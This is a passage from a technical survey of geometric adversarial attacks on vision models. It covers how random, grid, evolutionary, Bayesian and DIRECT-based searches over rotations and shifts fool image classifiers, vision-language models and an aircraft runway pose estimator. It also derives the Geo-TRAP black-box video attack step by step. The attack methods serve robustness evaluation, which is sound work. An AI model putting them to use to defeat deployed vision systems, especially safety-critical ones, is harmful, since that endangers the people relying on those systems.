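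### How vulnerability varies between images

The success of worst-of-10 looks even more impressive than it is, because one random transformation already does a lot of damage. On CIFAR-10, a single random transformation leaves accuracy at 60.9%. If every image had the same 60.9% chance of surviving each try, and the tries were independent, the share that survived ten would be

0.609¹⁰ ≈ 0.007

or under 1%. The measured figure is 20.1%. The same calculation for the other data sets also predicts too much damage (own calculation).

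| Data set | Accuracy after one random try | Predicted after ten | Measured after ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 94.2% | 55% | 73.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 60.9% | 0.7% | 20.1% |
| ImageNet | 63.4% | 1.0% | 47.8% |

The prediction assumes that the tries on any one image are independent and that the images are alike. The first assumption holds because Engstrom and colleagues drew the ten transformations at random for each image, so the second must be the false one.

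A simple invented mixture reproduces the CIFAR-10 figures. Let a third of the images fail under 5% of transformations and the other two thirds under 56%. Then the accuracy after one try and after ten is

⅓ × 0.95 + ⅔ × 0.44 ≈ 0.61

⅓ × 0.95¹⁰ + ⅔ × 0.44¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

Almost none of the fragile images survive ten tries, but about 60% of the sturdier ones do, and these survivors make up a fifth of all images. Many other mixtures would fit equally well, but all of them must include a sizeable group of images that rarely fail.

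Searching the full grid leaves only 2.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so most of the images that survive ten random tries do have a transformation that fools the model, but such transformations are uncommon enough for the random tries to miss.

The results differ on ImageNet, where the model classifies 31.4% of images correctly under every transformation in the grid and misclassifies another 24.0% before any transformation. The attack can succeed on the remaining 44.5%. Within this group, the model misclassifies the average image under roughly 28% of random transformations. If that rate held for every image, ten tries would fool the model on 96% of the group, but the measured share is about 63% (own calculations, approximate because a transformation sometimes corrects a wrong label). So even the vulnerable images differ greatly in how often a transformation fools the model.

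Engstrom and colleagues also counted the grid points at which the model misclassified each image. Most images were misclassified at only a few points, but a significant fraction were misclassified at 20% or more. On MNIST, this fraction was about a tenth of the digits that the model had first classified correctly.

The average success rate is a poor guide to how many queries an attacker needs to get one particular image misclassified. An attacker who can choose among many images has a much easier task, because they can try a few random transformations of each and move on from any that the model still classifies correctly.

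### Cropping and black corners

Engstrom and colleagues checked whether missing content or black corners explain the failures by training new models on images with the black canvas described earlier and running the searches again.

| Data set and frame | Clean | 25 shifts | 31 rotations | All 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 66.2% | 24.7% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, black canvas | 91.8% | 83.4% | 12.4% | 6.6% |
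| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 60.4% | 45.0% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, black canvas | 73.6% | 28.0% | 23.8% | 15.4% |

Lost content cannot explain the main result. With nothing cut off, the full grid still brings CIFAR-10 accuracy below 7%, and it leaves about half as much accuracy on ImageNet as it did with cropping. Cropping does seem to matter for shifts of CIFAR-10 images, since accuracy under shifts alone rises from 66.2% to 83.4% when the whole image stays in view. This makes sense because the images are only 32 pixels wide, so 3 pixels can hold a fair part of an animal's head.

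On the black canvas, the edge of the picture shows up as a tilted or displaced rectangle, and a model might react to that rectangle rather than to the objects inside it. This may be one reason the ImageNet model did worse on the canvas, though the experiment cannot confirm it.

Filling the gaps with a mirror image of the picture removes the black. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after one random transformation was then 66.4%, compared with 60.8% for black filling, so the black corners may cause a little of the damage from an average transformation. The grid search did slightly more harm with mirror filling, leaving 5.4% accuracy compared with 8.1% for black filling. However, the main experiment gave 2.8% for black filling with a matching set-up, so a difference of 3 points is weak evidence.

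Models can still learn to depend on how the border is filled. In the same experiments, a CIFAR-10 model trained on randomly rotated and shifted images with black filling kept 59.9% accuracy under a grid search with black filling but only 40.6% under one with mirrored filling. Published figures are therefore not directly comparable unless they use the same filling, although the failures appear with all three types.

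### Shifts and rotations on newer models

These models are convolutional networks from 2017 to 2019. Many vision systems now use transformers, which cut an image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turn each patch into a list of numbers before comparing them. Shifting the image by 3 pixels changes the content of every patch, so the basic design doesn't guarantee the same output.

Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, tried 169 shifts, up to 6 pixels along each axis, on two sizes of XCiT, a transformer with some convolutional layers. The worst shift for each image lowered ImageNet accuracy from 82.0% to 70.9% for the larger model and from 70.4% to 50.9% for the smaller one. As with the older networks, a single random shift did far less damage, changing the larger model's prediction on only 8.6% of images.

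XCiT and the older ImageNet network can't be ranked on these numbers because the tests used different kinds of shifts. The 2017 shifts reached 24 pixels, came from a grid of only 25 and left black strips. Michaeli and Soudry used "cyclic" shifts, where pixels that leave one side of the image reappear on the other. Since no camera does this, they also moved a cropping window across a larger photograph. In that test, a plain vision transformer lost more accuracy than XCiT and two other partly convolutional or hierarchical designs. With shifts of a fraction of a pixel, the plain transformer did better than those three.

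They trace the sensitivity partly to aliasing, the distortion that appears when a network reduces the resolution of its internal signals without smoothing them first. To test this, they rebuilt XCiT to avoid aliasing and removed other parts that treat positions unequally. The larger rebuilt model's accuracy fell only from 81.8% to 81.3% under the same 169 shifts, but it took seven times as long to train.

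More training data has not removed the problem either. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two widely used image encoders (networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers), DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, the latter trained on a dataset of two billion images. A realistic one-pixel shift, like a slight movement of the camera, significantly changed the output for about 40% of test images. Models built to withstand cyclic shifts still failed under realistic one-pixel shifts 11% of the time.

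The evidence on small rotations is more favourable. Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) rotated images of written characters in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?* and found that the outputs of several encoders, including CLIP and DINOv2, stayed similar up to about 30 degrees and diverged beyond that. But these similarities are averaged over many characters, so each image could still have a few angles that change the output sharply, which would be enough for the grid search to succeed.

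Vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, are harder to test because they have no fixed list of classes, so researchers count how often the answer changes. *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya, 2025) used rotations of 30 degrees each way, on a canvas enlarged so that nothing was cropped, and eight cyclic sideways shifts of 4 to 16 pixels. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (Wani, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on a small Qwen3-VL model with a different set of questions. For each model, the table gives the share of tries that changed the answer, then the share of images on which at least one try did.

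| Model | Source | Rotation: tries, images | Shift: tries, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8%, 17% | 6%, 17% |
| InternVL | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 12%, 21% | 5%, 14% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 16%, 27% | 5%, 14% |
| GPT-4o | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8%, 15% | 8%, 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Rosenfeld and colleagues | 8%, 16% | 7%, 17% |
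| Qwen3-VL-2B | Wani and colleagues | 12%, 17% | 6%, 17% |

As in the CIFAR-10 results, the changes caused by shifts are concentrated in a minority of unstable images. If every image had an independent 8% chance of a changed answer at each of eight shifts, GPT-4o would change its answer at least once on 49% of images (own calculation), but it did so on only 19%.

A changed answer is not always a successful attack, because the original answer may have been wrong. In tests by Wani and colleagues, rotations turned 390 correct answers into wrong ones and 262 wrong answers into correct ones. Rotation can also change the correct answer to a question, such as whether a squirrel is climbing up. Rosenfeld and colleagues separated these orientation-dependent questions from the rest and rotated the images through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation-dependent questions changed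 more often, as they should, but a considerable number of the others changed too.

Two angles make a very light search, and trying all 31 angles from the 2017 grid could only increase the number of images with a changed answer. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash are several generations old, so their results may not carry over to current commercial models. Size alone does not seem to help, since Wani and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more stable.

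*GeoBench* (2025), a test of geometry problems, appears to contradict these findings. Random rotations of up to 20 degrees left the scores of Qwen models almost unchanged. But an average score can stay the same while some answers become right and others become wrong, and a single random rotation is a much weaker test than the worst of many. Some of the problems may not depend on the image, since Qwen2-VL-7B scored 23.7% on one type both with and without it.

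Larger changes of orientation lower average scores. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested open vision-language models on 133 image changes of varying kind and strength. On a benchmark of mainly visual questions, a vertical flip lowered scores more than 39 of the 42 other changes did at their highest strength. Only zoom blur, elastic warping and upsampling, which resizes the image, lowered them more. Rotation also resamples the image, so part of its effect on these models could come from interpolation rather than the new angle.

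Rotation also affects models that reconstruct a three-dimensional scene from a set of photographs. *Which Way Is Up?* (2026) tested such models on sets of 12 photographs and found that rotating a few of them made every model less accurate at working out where the cameras had been.

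## Searching a handful of transformation parameters

Ten random transformations fool a model on many images, but the remaining images need a longer search. Gradients guide that search poorly when there are so few parameters. An attacker who can make hundreds or thousands of queries can search in several ways.

| Method | How it chooses the next query | Output it needs for one image | Where it breaks down |
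|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | At random | Label | Misses rare failures |
| Grid | From a fixed list | Label | Grows exponentially with the number of parameters |
| Evolutionary search | Mixes and alters the best candidates so far | Scores | Results vary from run to run |
| Bayesian optimisation | Fits a model of the scores and picks a promising point | Scores | Heavy computation after many queries |
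| DIRECT | Divides the search space and samples promising boxes | Scores | Slows sharply with more parameters |

Random sampling and grids don't use earlier results, but the other three methods need a measure of how close each candidate is to succeeding. For a single image, this can be the margin by which the correct class leads, which falls below zero when the label changes. If the model returns only labels, there is almost no information to guide the search.

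### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates and makes new ones from the best of them. *Addressing Model Vulnerability to Distributional Shifts over Image Transformation Sets* (Volpi and Murino, 2019) compares this with random search on chains of colour and contrast changes. The attacker again has a few parameters and no gradients, although these changes are not warps. Volpi and Murino wanted one chain that would fool a model on as many images as possible, so each evaluation meant running a set of images through the model and measuring its accuracy.

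The search starts with ten random chains. In each generation, it picks parents, favouring the chains that lower accuracy most, and joins the beginning of one parent to the end of another. It then replaces each step of the new chain with a random one 10% of the time. With three steps per chain, there are about 9.4 million possible chains.

On MNIST digits, the best of 10,000 random transformation chains cut accuracy from 99.3% to 16.0%. The best of six evolutionary runs, each with 1,000 evaluations, cut it to 12.2%. After about 310 evaluations, an average run had found a chain more damaging than 99.9% of random ones.

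Evolutionary search had a greater advantage over random search in a larger search space. With five steps per chain, Volpi and Murino attacked a face detector that normally found 87.8% of faces. Random search lowered this to 51.6% with 15,000 evaluations, while the best of six evolutionary runs lowered it to 17.4%, with about 6,000 evaluations across all six. But the evolutionary results had a standard deviation of 13.4 percentage points across four sets of photographs, compared with 1.4 for random search. An attacker who can run the evolutionary search only once may get a poor result. Attackers also use genetic search, a form of evolutionary search, for less regular warps such as wrinkles.

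### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation uses every earlier result to choose the next query. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2022) explains its two parts. A surrogate model, often a Gaussian process, predicts the score at each untested setting and how uncertain that prediction is. An acquisition function rates how useful a query at each setting would be. The attacker queries the setting with the highest rating, updates the surrogate and repeats.

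Suppose the surrogate predicts a margin of 0.5 at 10 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and a margin of 1.0 at 25 degrees, with a standard deviation of 0.8. The predicted margin is closer to zero at 10 degrees, but its standard deviation is so small that a query there would almost surely fail. At 25 degrees, the margin has about an 11% chance of being below zero, so that angle is the better choice (own calculation, assuming normally distributed predictions).

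This careful choice suits attackers who can make few queries, and *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Bayesian Optimization* (2019) recommends Bayesian optimisation as a standard baseline for them. The paper explains that the method doesn't work directly on pixels because even a small image has far more dimensions than it normally handles. The paper's attack therefore searches over low-resolution perturbations and enlarges them. Rotations and shifts have so few parameters that they don't need this reduction.

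Bayesian optimisation can also choose the starting point for a gradient attack. *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* uses it this way for transformations of three-dimensional objects, because a gradient attack that starts at a random point can get stuck among weak transformations.

The main drawback is the amount of computation the attacker must do. Fitting an exact Gaussian process to q query results takes time proportional to q³, so fitting ten times as many results takes about a thousand times as long.

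### How DIRECT divides the search space

A surrogate model can only predict that a region is unpromising. Lipschitz optimisation can rule it out, provided the attacker knows how fast the margin can change. Suppose the margin is 2.0 at 0 degrees and 1.4 at 20 degrees, and cannot change by more than K per degree. The lowest value it could reach between the two angles is

(2.0 + 1.4)/2 − 20K/2 = 1.7 − 10K

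If K is 0.1, the margin stays at 0.7 or above, so no angle in between can fool the model. If K is 0.3, the margin could fall to −1.3, and the attacker has to keep searching. The smallest valid K is the Lipschitz constant. Computing it exactly for a neural network is NP-hard and impractical for large networks. A large overestimate rules out few angles.

DIRECT, short for "dividing rectangles", chooses where to search without knowing K. Jones, Perttunen and Stuckman introduced it in 1993, and *The DIRECT algorithm* (Jones and Martins, 2020) reviews how it works and later improvements. *Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-Scale Neural Networks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adapts DIRECT into GeoRobust, a black-box tool that searches for the combination of rotation, shift and scaling with the lowest margin.

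A search might cover rotations of up to 30 degrees and sideways shifts of up to 24 pixels, in either direction. GeoRobust first rescales each parameter to run from 0 to 1, which turns the search space into a square (or a cube, with three parameters). It queries the centre of the square first, which is the unchanged image. It then queries the four points a third of a side from the centre, which are rotations of 20 degrees and shifts of 16 pixels in either direction.

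| Round | Rotation | Shift | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0° | 0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −20° | 0 | 1.4 |
| 1 | +20° | 0 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0° | −16 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 0° | +16 | 1.2 |
| 2 | +20° | −16 | 1.1 |
| 2 | +20° | +16 | 0.3 |

After the first round, GeoRobust cuts the square into boxes so that each has one query at its centre. It first cuts along the parameter that gave the lowest margin, here rotation, which makes three full-height strips. It then cuts the middle strip into three small squares, one for each shift. The points at −20 and +20 degrees stay at the centres of the two large outer strips. This order puts the best result in a large box, and the search favours large boxes later.

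GeoRobust defines a box's size as half its longest side, so the strips have size 1/2 and the small squares 1/6. If the attacker knew K, now measured per side of the square, the margin anywhere in a box could be no lower than

margin at the centre − K × size

DIRECT selects every box that would have the lowest such bound for at least one positive value of K. The bound must also improve on the best margin so far by a small minimum amount, which stops the search from wasting queries on tiny boxes. Here only the right-hand strip qualifies. Its bound is 0.9 − K/2, which is lower for every positive K than the bounds of the best small square (1.2 − K/6) and the left-hand strip (1.4 − K/2).

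In the second round, GeoRobust divides only the long side of that strip. It queries shifts of −16 and +16 pixels at 20 degrees and cuts the strip into three squares. One square has a margin of 0.3, the lowest so far, which gives it a bound of 0.3 − K/6. The undivided left-hand strip has a bound of 1.4 − K/2. The square has the lower bound when K is below 3.3, and the strip does when K is above 3.3, so both qualify for the third round.

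Small values of K favour boxes with low margins at the centre, while large values favour big boxes that the search has barely explored. DIRECT selects both kinds of box, so it can refine a good result and explore elsewhere in the same round. After two rounds and seven queries, the third round would query four points around the best result and two in the left-hand strip.

Wang and colleagues changed the selection rule to choose more boxes per round, because a GPU can test a batch of images almost as quickly as one. This helps someone testing their own model, who cares mainly about time. An attacker who pays for each query may prefer the original rule, since testing the extra boxes takes more queries.

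### What the guarantee requires

DIRECT always divides at least one of the largest boxes, so every part of the search space eventually lies in a small box. If the margin is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that some finite K bounds its rate of change, the search must approach the true minimum. Wang and colleagues prove that warping with bilinear interpolation is Lipschitz continuous, as each pixel's brightness changes at a limited rate with the parameters. The margin is then Lipschitz continuous if the neural network is.

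They also bound the number of rounds. In the worst case, each round divides only one box. After T rounds with n parameters, the gap e between the best margin found and the true minimum satisfies

e < K / (T + 1)^(1/n)

so reaching a chosen error takes a number of rounds of order

(K/e)ⁿ

With K = 10 and e = 0.5, this gives 20 rounds for one parameter, 8,000 for three and 160,000 for four. An evenly spaced grid with m values per parameter has an error of at most K/(2m), so it needs 10,000 queries for four parameters (own calculation). The proven worst case is therefore no better than a grid. The search can only save queries by finding good regions early, which the theorem does not guarantee.

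K has not gone away either. DIRECT can choose its next box without K, but the attacker needs K to know how close the search has come to the minimum. GeoRobust therefore estimates K from the queries. It records the steepest slope between a box's centre and the points sampled around it, takes the largest slope found anywhere, and calculates

estimated lower bound = best margin − largest slope × distance from the centre of the best box to its edge

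The distance is the sum of the half-widths of all the box's sides. In the worked example, the steepest slope is (2.0 − 0.9)/(1/3) = 3.3, and the half-widths of the best square add up to 1/3. The estimated lower bound is 0.3 − 3.3 × 1/3 = −0.8, so GeoRobust has not fooled the model but cannot show that it is robust either. If the estimate is above zero, GeoRobust counts the image as verified.

That verification assumes that the best box contains the true minimum and that the largest observed slope is at least as steep as any slope that matters. The slope between two sampled points can never exceed the true K, but it can be much smaller.

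Suppose a model's margin is 2.0 at every rotation except between 23 and 26 degrees, where it dips below zero. On a range of 30 degrees each way, nine evenly spaced queries fall 6.7 degrees apart, including two at 20 and 26.7 degrees. All nine return 2.0, so every recorded slope is zero and the estimated lower bound is 2.0. The image would count as verified even though the model misclassifies it at 25 degrees. Dividing each box once more would find the dip at 24.4 degrees, but that search could still miss a narrower dip.

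Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, avoid this problem by deriving a limit on the slope from the geometry of camera movement. This limit applies to the brightness of each pixel, not to the classifier's margin. They pass the resulting pixel ranges to a verifier that analyzes the network itself, so the method needs access that a black-box tester does not have.

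### GeoRobust on ImageNet classifiers

Wang and colleagues compared GeoRobust with random and grid search on a ResNet-50 with 74% clean accuracy. They limited rotation to 20 degrees, shifts to 22.4 pixels in each direction and scaling to 10%. The table gives the remaining accuracy and the queries per image.

| Transformations | GeoRobust | Random search | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 58%, 667 | 58%, 2,000 | 58%, 2,000 |
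| Scaling | 59%, 679 | 59%, 2,000 | 59%, 2,000 |
| Shift | 57%, 1,046 | 57%, 4,000 | 59%, 5,000 |
| Rotation and scaling | 54%, 1,096 | 56%, 4,000 | 56%, 5,000 |
| Rotation and shift | 46%, 1,187 | 51%, 6,000 | 49%, 10,000 |
| Scaling and shift | 57%, 1,170 | 60%, 6,000 | 57%, 10,000 |
| All three | 46%, 1,295 | 49%, 8,000 | 46%, 100,000 |

All three methods gave the same accuracy with one parameter. With all four (shift has two), GeoRobust matched a grid search that used 77 times as many queries, and it took 4.5 seconds per image compared with 251 for the grid search. An even grid with 1,295 queries would test only about six values per parameter (own calculation), so GeoRobust probably gained a lot by concentrating its queries in promising regions.

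Random search did slightly worse when it could scale the image as well as shift it. The model's accuracy under attack was 57% with shifts alone and 60% with both, although the combined search space includes every pure shift and the combined search had 2,000 more queries. For some images, adding scaling probably made successful transformations a smaller share of the search space.

The comparison favours GeoRobust in two ways. Random search had about three to six times as many queries, but nobody measured how well it would have done with as few as GeoRobust used. It might have come close, since Engstrom and colleagues found that even ten random tries cause much of the drop in accuracy. GeoRobust's figures are also verified accuracy, which by the paper's definition excludes images whose estimated lower bound is below zero, even if the search never fooled the model. The other columns exclude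 only images that the model misclassified, so a lower figure for GeoRobust may reflect a cautious estimate as well as a better search.

The researchers' benchmark of 18 ImageNet classifiers reports the two kinds of accuracy separately. It used all three transformations with the same limits and allowed up to 3,000 queries per image. The averages ranged from 805 to 1,661 queries, with successes and failures both included. GeoRobust continues after its first success in search of the worst case, so an attacker who needs only one wrong label could stop sooner. These are some of the results:

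| Model | Parameters, millions | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | 22 | 64.4% | 10.6% | 9.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 78.4% | 54.0% | 31.1% |
| Wide ResNet-50 | 69 | 81.6% | 49.4% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 45 | 80.0% | 54.2% | 48.2% |
| ViT-32 | 88 | 75.6% | 23.4% | 19.0% |
| ViT-16 | 86 | 81.4% | 41.2% | 34.2% |
| Large ViT-16 | 300 | 83.4% | 49.2% | 40.2% |
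| Swin | 88 | 80.2% | 34.6% | 13.2% |
| BEiT | 65 | 83.8% | 56.4% | 52.0% |
| Large BEiT | 230 | 85.6% | 65.6% | 58.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of images that GeoRobust left undecided. It is 23 percentage points for ResNet-50 and 21 for the Swin transformer, so the search gives little information about the true worst case for many of their images.

Wang and colleagues conclude that models with more parameters tend to be more robust, and that making a network deeper helps more than making it wider. The first claim holds within some families, such as ViT-16 and BEiT, but across all 18 models the rank correlation between parameter count and accuracy under attack is only about 0.23 (own calculation). ViT-16 and ViT-32 are almost the same size, yet ViT-16, which uses smaller patches, kept 41.2% accuracy while ViT-32 kept 23.4%. The evidence on depth comes mainly from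 a few ResNets, and ResNet-152 did no better than ResNet-101.

Adversarial training on pixel changes helped little. An Inception v3 model trained this way kept 30.6% accuracy, compared with 28.2% for the ordinary version.

### More parameters and SimpleDIRECT

According to Jones and Martins, DIRECT usually works well on problems with up to about six parameters, but the number of evaluations it needs can rise quickly as parameters are added. In their example, DIRECT came within 1% of the minimum of a standard two-parameter test function in 51 evaluations. When they added a third parameter that had no effect on the function, it needed 839, because DIRECT explores a useless parameter as thoroughly as the others. The extra parameter would not slow random search, because it does not change the share of candidates that succeed.

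DIRECT also samples only the centres of boxes, so it can approach the limits of the search space but never reach them. With a limit of 30 degrees, it can try 20, then 26.7, then 28.9, so it approaches the most damaging setting only gradually if that setting is at the limit. DIRECT is known to be slow at refining a solution to high accuracy, but this matters little to an attacker, who only needs the margin to drop below zero.

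Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched over many more parameters in *A Black-Box Evaluation Framework for Semantic Robustness in Bird's Eye View Detection*. The models they tested combine pictures from six cameras around a car into a top-down map of nearby objects. Scaling and shifting each picture separately, with two parameters for each operation, gives 24 parameters.

The SimpleDIRECT variant drops one of DIRECT's selection conditions. It ranks the remaining boxes by their current result plus the improvement that the steepest nearby slope would allow, then keeps the few best, always including the largest box. The slopes only guide the search here, so underestimating them may waste queries but does not produce a false verification.

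Each method had 2,000 queries on five video frames and was scored by how many real objects two versions of a detector called PETR still found. The times are averages that also include tests with colour changes and motion blur.

| Search over scaling and shifts | PETR with ResNet-50: objects, minutes | PETR with VoVNet: objects, minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 38.4 | 36.4 |
| Random search | 19.6, 8.2 | 10.8, 7.6 |
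| Bayesian optimisation | 15.6, 55.1 | 7.6, 29.0 |
| DIRECT | 13.8, 9.5 | 9.4, 7.8 |
| SimpleDIRECT | 14.4, 9.6 | 7.2, 7.8 |

All three guided searches beat random search, but five frames are too few to rank them against one another. They differed much more clearly in running time, with Bayesian optimisation taking about four to six times as long as either version of DIRECT. On the ResNet-50 version, setting every parameter to its upper limit, with no search, left 19.2 objects, about the same as the best of 2,000 random settings. With 24 parameters, a random setting rarely has most of them near their limits.

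### Searching for errors in an aircraft landing system

The same search can find large numerical errors instead of wrong labels. Theau and Ducoffe (2026), in *Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation*, applied GeoRobust to a system that estimates an aircraft's position from a photograph of the runway. A neural network finds the runway's four corners in the image, and a geometric solver then calculates the camera's position from them. On 1,000 unaltered images, the median error was about 200 metres.

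They attacked 100 images by rotating them, as if the aircraft had rolled, and in some tests also changed the contrast. An attack succeeded if it pushed the position error above 1,000 metres. GeoRobust used 1,000 metres minus the error as its margin. They compared GeoRobust with random search and with APGD, a gradient attack with full access to the system.

GeoRobust caused the most failures at every rotation limit from 2 to 30 degrees. With rotation alone, the gradient attack did no better than random search, and it did worse once contrast was included. Its results had been similar on rotated photographs in classification. With rotations of up to 10 degrees and moderate contrast changes, GeoRobust raised the median error above 1,000 metres within two seconds per image, while the gradient attack levelled off at about 500. With rotations of up to 30 degrees and extreme contrast changes, the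 system exceeded the error limit on almost every image after GeoRobust's search.

Part of the gradient attack's weakness may come from the solver. The usual solver doesn't provide gradients, so Theau and Ducoffe replaced it with a version that does. The two solvers had similar median errors on ordinary images, but the replacement made more extreme errors on some. Theau and Ducoffe instead attribute the attack's poor results to the uneven loss, which fits the earlier findings on rotations.

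The failures include cases where the system could not find the runway. The solver needs at least four corners to calculate a position, so when it had fewer, the researchers recorded an error of 5,000 metres. These cases and wrong positions both count as failures, but they could have very different consequences in flight, because a system that finds no runway can report that it has no position, while a wrong position may look valid.

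The penalty also weakens the mathematical guarantee. A tiny extra rotation can make the detector lose the runway, and the recorded error then jumps to 5,000 metres, which no finite K allows. *Global Truncated Loss Minimization for Robust and Threshold-Resilient Geometric Estimation* (2026) notes that DIRECT cannot guarantee the optimum for such functions and reports inaccurate results in practice. Theau and Ducoffe prove that the landing system meets the Lipschitz condition only if the detector keeps selecting the same runway detection and the corners stay in a usable arrangement. They left shifts out of the tests because a shift can change which detection is selected.

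They also report that GeoRobust discarded over 80% of the search area within ten rounds, and suggest that a slower exact verifier could then check only the rest. But the remaining area counts only the boxes that currently qualify for further search, and other boxes may qualify later. In the worked example, only the right-hand strip qualifies after the first round, which leaves 33% of the area. After the second round the left-hand strip qualifies again, and the remaining area rises to 44%. Jones and Martins show a similar problem on a test function with many valleys, where after 415 evaluations one of the lowest points lay in a box that DIRECT was not selecting. An exact verifier that checked only the selected boxes could miss the worst failure.

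The study's own results show why a failed attack does not prove that a system is robust. Theau and Ducoffe measured how much roll, up to 45 degrees, each attack needed to make the system fail on more than 90% of images. They describe the region where attacks reach 45 degrees without success as a zone of guaranteed robustness. At most distances from the runway, the gradient attack reached that limit without success, but GeoRobust needed only about 15 degrees at close range and about 30 degrees farther away.

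## How Geo-TRAP warps one noise frame across a video

Geo-TRAP (short for "geometric transformed perturbations") warps the added noise, whereas the attacks in the last two sections warp the picture. Li and colleagues designed it for video classifiers, which label a short video with the action or gesture it shows.

Video is an expensive target for an attacker who estimates gradients, because each frame adds as many dimensions as a whole image. The tests of Geo-TRAP used videos of 16 frames. If each frame has 112 by 112 pixels and three colour channels, one video contains

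16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112

pixel values. Geo-TRAP makes the noise for all 16 frames by warping a single noise frame, and otherwise closely follows the bandit attack in *Prior Convictions*.

### The attack step by step

Let x be the video, g the true gradient of the loss at x, and v the attacker's running estimate of g. Here the attacker wants to lower the loss L, whereas the earlier sections used a loss that the attacker wants to raise. The estimate v starts at zero, and the attacker repeats these steps:

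1. Draw one noise frame r, with a separate random number for each pixel value, from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. Draw D warp parameters φₜ for each frame t from the same distribution.
3. Warp r once for each frame, so that uₜ = T(r; φₜ), and stack the results into a pattern u as large as the video.
4. Query the model at x + σ(v + δu) and at x + σ(v − δu), where σ and δ are small fixed numbers.
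5. Use the two losses to compute an update Δ, and replace v with v − ηΔ.
6. Replace x with x − h × sign(v), and clip any pixel value that has moved more than ε from the original video.
7. Stop if the model now gives a wrong label (or the chosen label, in a targeted attack).

Geo-TRAP draws new warp parameters in every iteration and discards them after two queries. It carries over only the estimate v and the altered video to the next iteration. The searches in the previous section instead looked for one setting of the parameters that fools the model.

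Each iteration uses two queries for the update and a third to check the label. *Motion-Excited Sampler* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2020), whose attack has the same structure, counts all three, so its limit of 60,000 queries allows 20,000 iterations. Geo-TRAP uses the same step sizes. With pixel values from 0 to 1, σ, δ and η are all 0.1 and h is 0.025. The main experiments allow pixel values to change by up to 10 out of 255, or about 0.039, so two steps of size h in the same direction reach the limit.

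For untargeted attacks, Li and colleagues use a loss based on the probability p of the correct class and the probability p′ of the runner-up. With K = p − p′ + m, where m is a small positive margin, the loss is

L = max(0, min(K²/m, K))

While the correct class has the highest probability, K is at least m, so K²/m is at least K and the loss is p − p′ + m (own simplification). This is the margin loss from the first section, computed from probabilities, plus the constant m. For targeted attacks, the loss is the negative logarithm of the target class's probability.

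### From the surrogate loss to two queries

The attacker wants v to point in the same direction as g, which means making the inner product g · v large. The attack expresses this goal as a surrogate loss, a second loss that the attacker minimises in order to improve the estimate:

ℓ(v) = −g · v

The attacker doesn't know g, but can estimate ℓ for any pattern w with a finite difference:

ℓ(w) ≈ −[L(x + σw) − L(x)] / σ

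To find out how v should change, the attacker compares the surrogate loss on either side of v along the random pattern u:

Δ = u × [ℓ(v + δu) − ℓ(v − δu)] / δ

Substituting the estimate of ℓ into this formula gives two terms that contain L(x), and they cancel. That leaves only two losses to measure:

Δ = u × [L(x + σ(v − δu)) − L(x + σ(v + δu))] / (σδ)

The order of the losses is easy to get wrong. The loss from the query that subtracts δu comes first, because of the minus sign in the surrogate loss. (Li and colleagues also scale the gradient estimate to length 1, but leave this out of their formulas for simplicity.)

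For small steps, the difference between the two losses is about −2σδ(g · u). The update v − ηΔ is then approximately

v + 2η(g · u)u

The attacker adds some of u to v when u points partly along the gradient g, and subtracts some when u points partly against it, since g · u is then negative. In both cases g · v rises by 2η(g · u)², which can't be negative (own derivation). Each update also adds a lot of noise unrelated to the gradient, but this noise points in a different direction each time, while the useful parts add up. A good estimate therefore builds up over many iterations, as long as the gradient changes slowly.

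### A sign error in the pseudocode

The pseudocode for Geo-TRAP puts the two losses in the opposite order from the equation in the paper's main text. The derivation above agrees with the equation.

A small example shows what the wrong sign would do. Suppose v is still zero, and the loss is 0.598 when the attacker adds the pattern and 0.602 when the attacker subtracts it. Adding the pattern is clearly better for the attacker. With the step sizes above, the correct formula gives

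Δ = u × (0.602 − 0.598) / 0.01 = 0.4u

so v becomes −0.04u. The next step subtracts h × sign(v) from the video, which means adding h × sign(u), and the loss falls. The pseudocode gives Δ = −0.4u instead. The attacker would then subtract the pattern and make the model more confident in the correct label.

The paper's attacks succeed, so the experiments almost certainly used the correct sign. The pseudocode in *Motion-Excited Sampler* has the losses in the right order. The estimator in *Prior Convictions* is correct, but the printed update adds Δ to the estimate when the paper's definitions require subtracting it.

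### Three families of warp

Li and colleagues describe three kinds of warp, with three, four and six parameters per frame. In the matrix form from the first section, they are:

```
Translation-dilation    Similarity        Affine
D = 3                   D = 4             D = 6

| s  0  c |             |  a  b  c |      | a  b  c |
| 0  s  f |             | -b  a  f |      | d  e  f |
| 0  0  1 |             |  0  0  1 |      | 0  0  1 |
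```

Translation-dilation is the default, and its scale is s. The scale of a similarity transformation, which adds rotation, is √(a² + b²).

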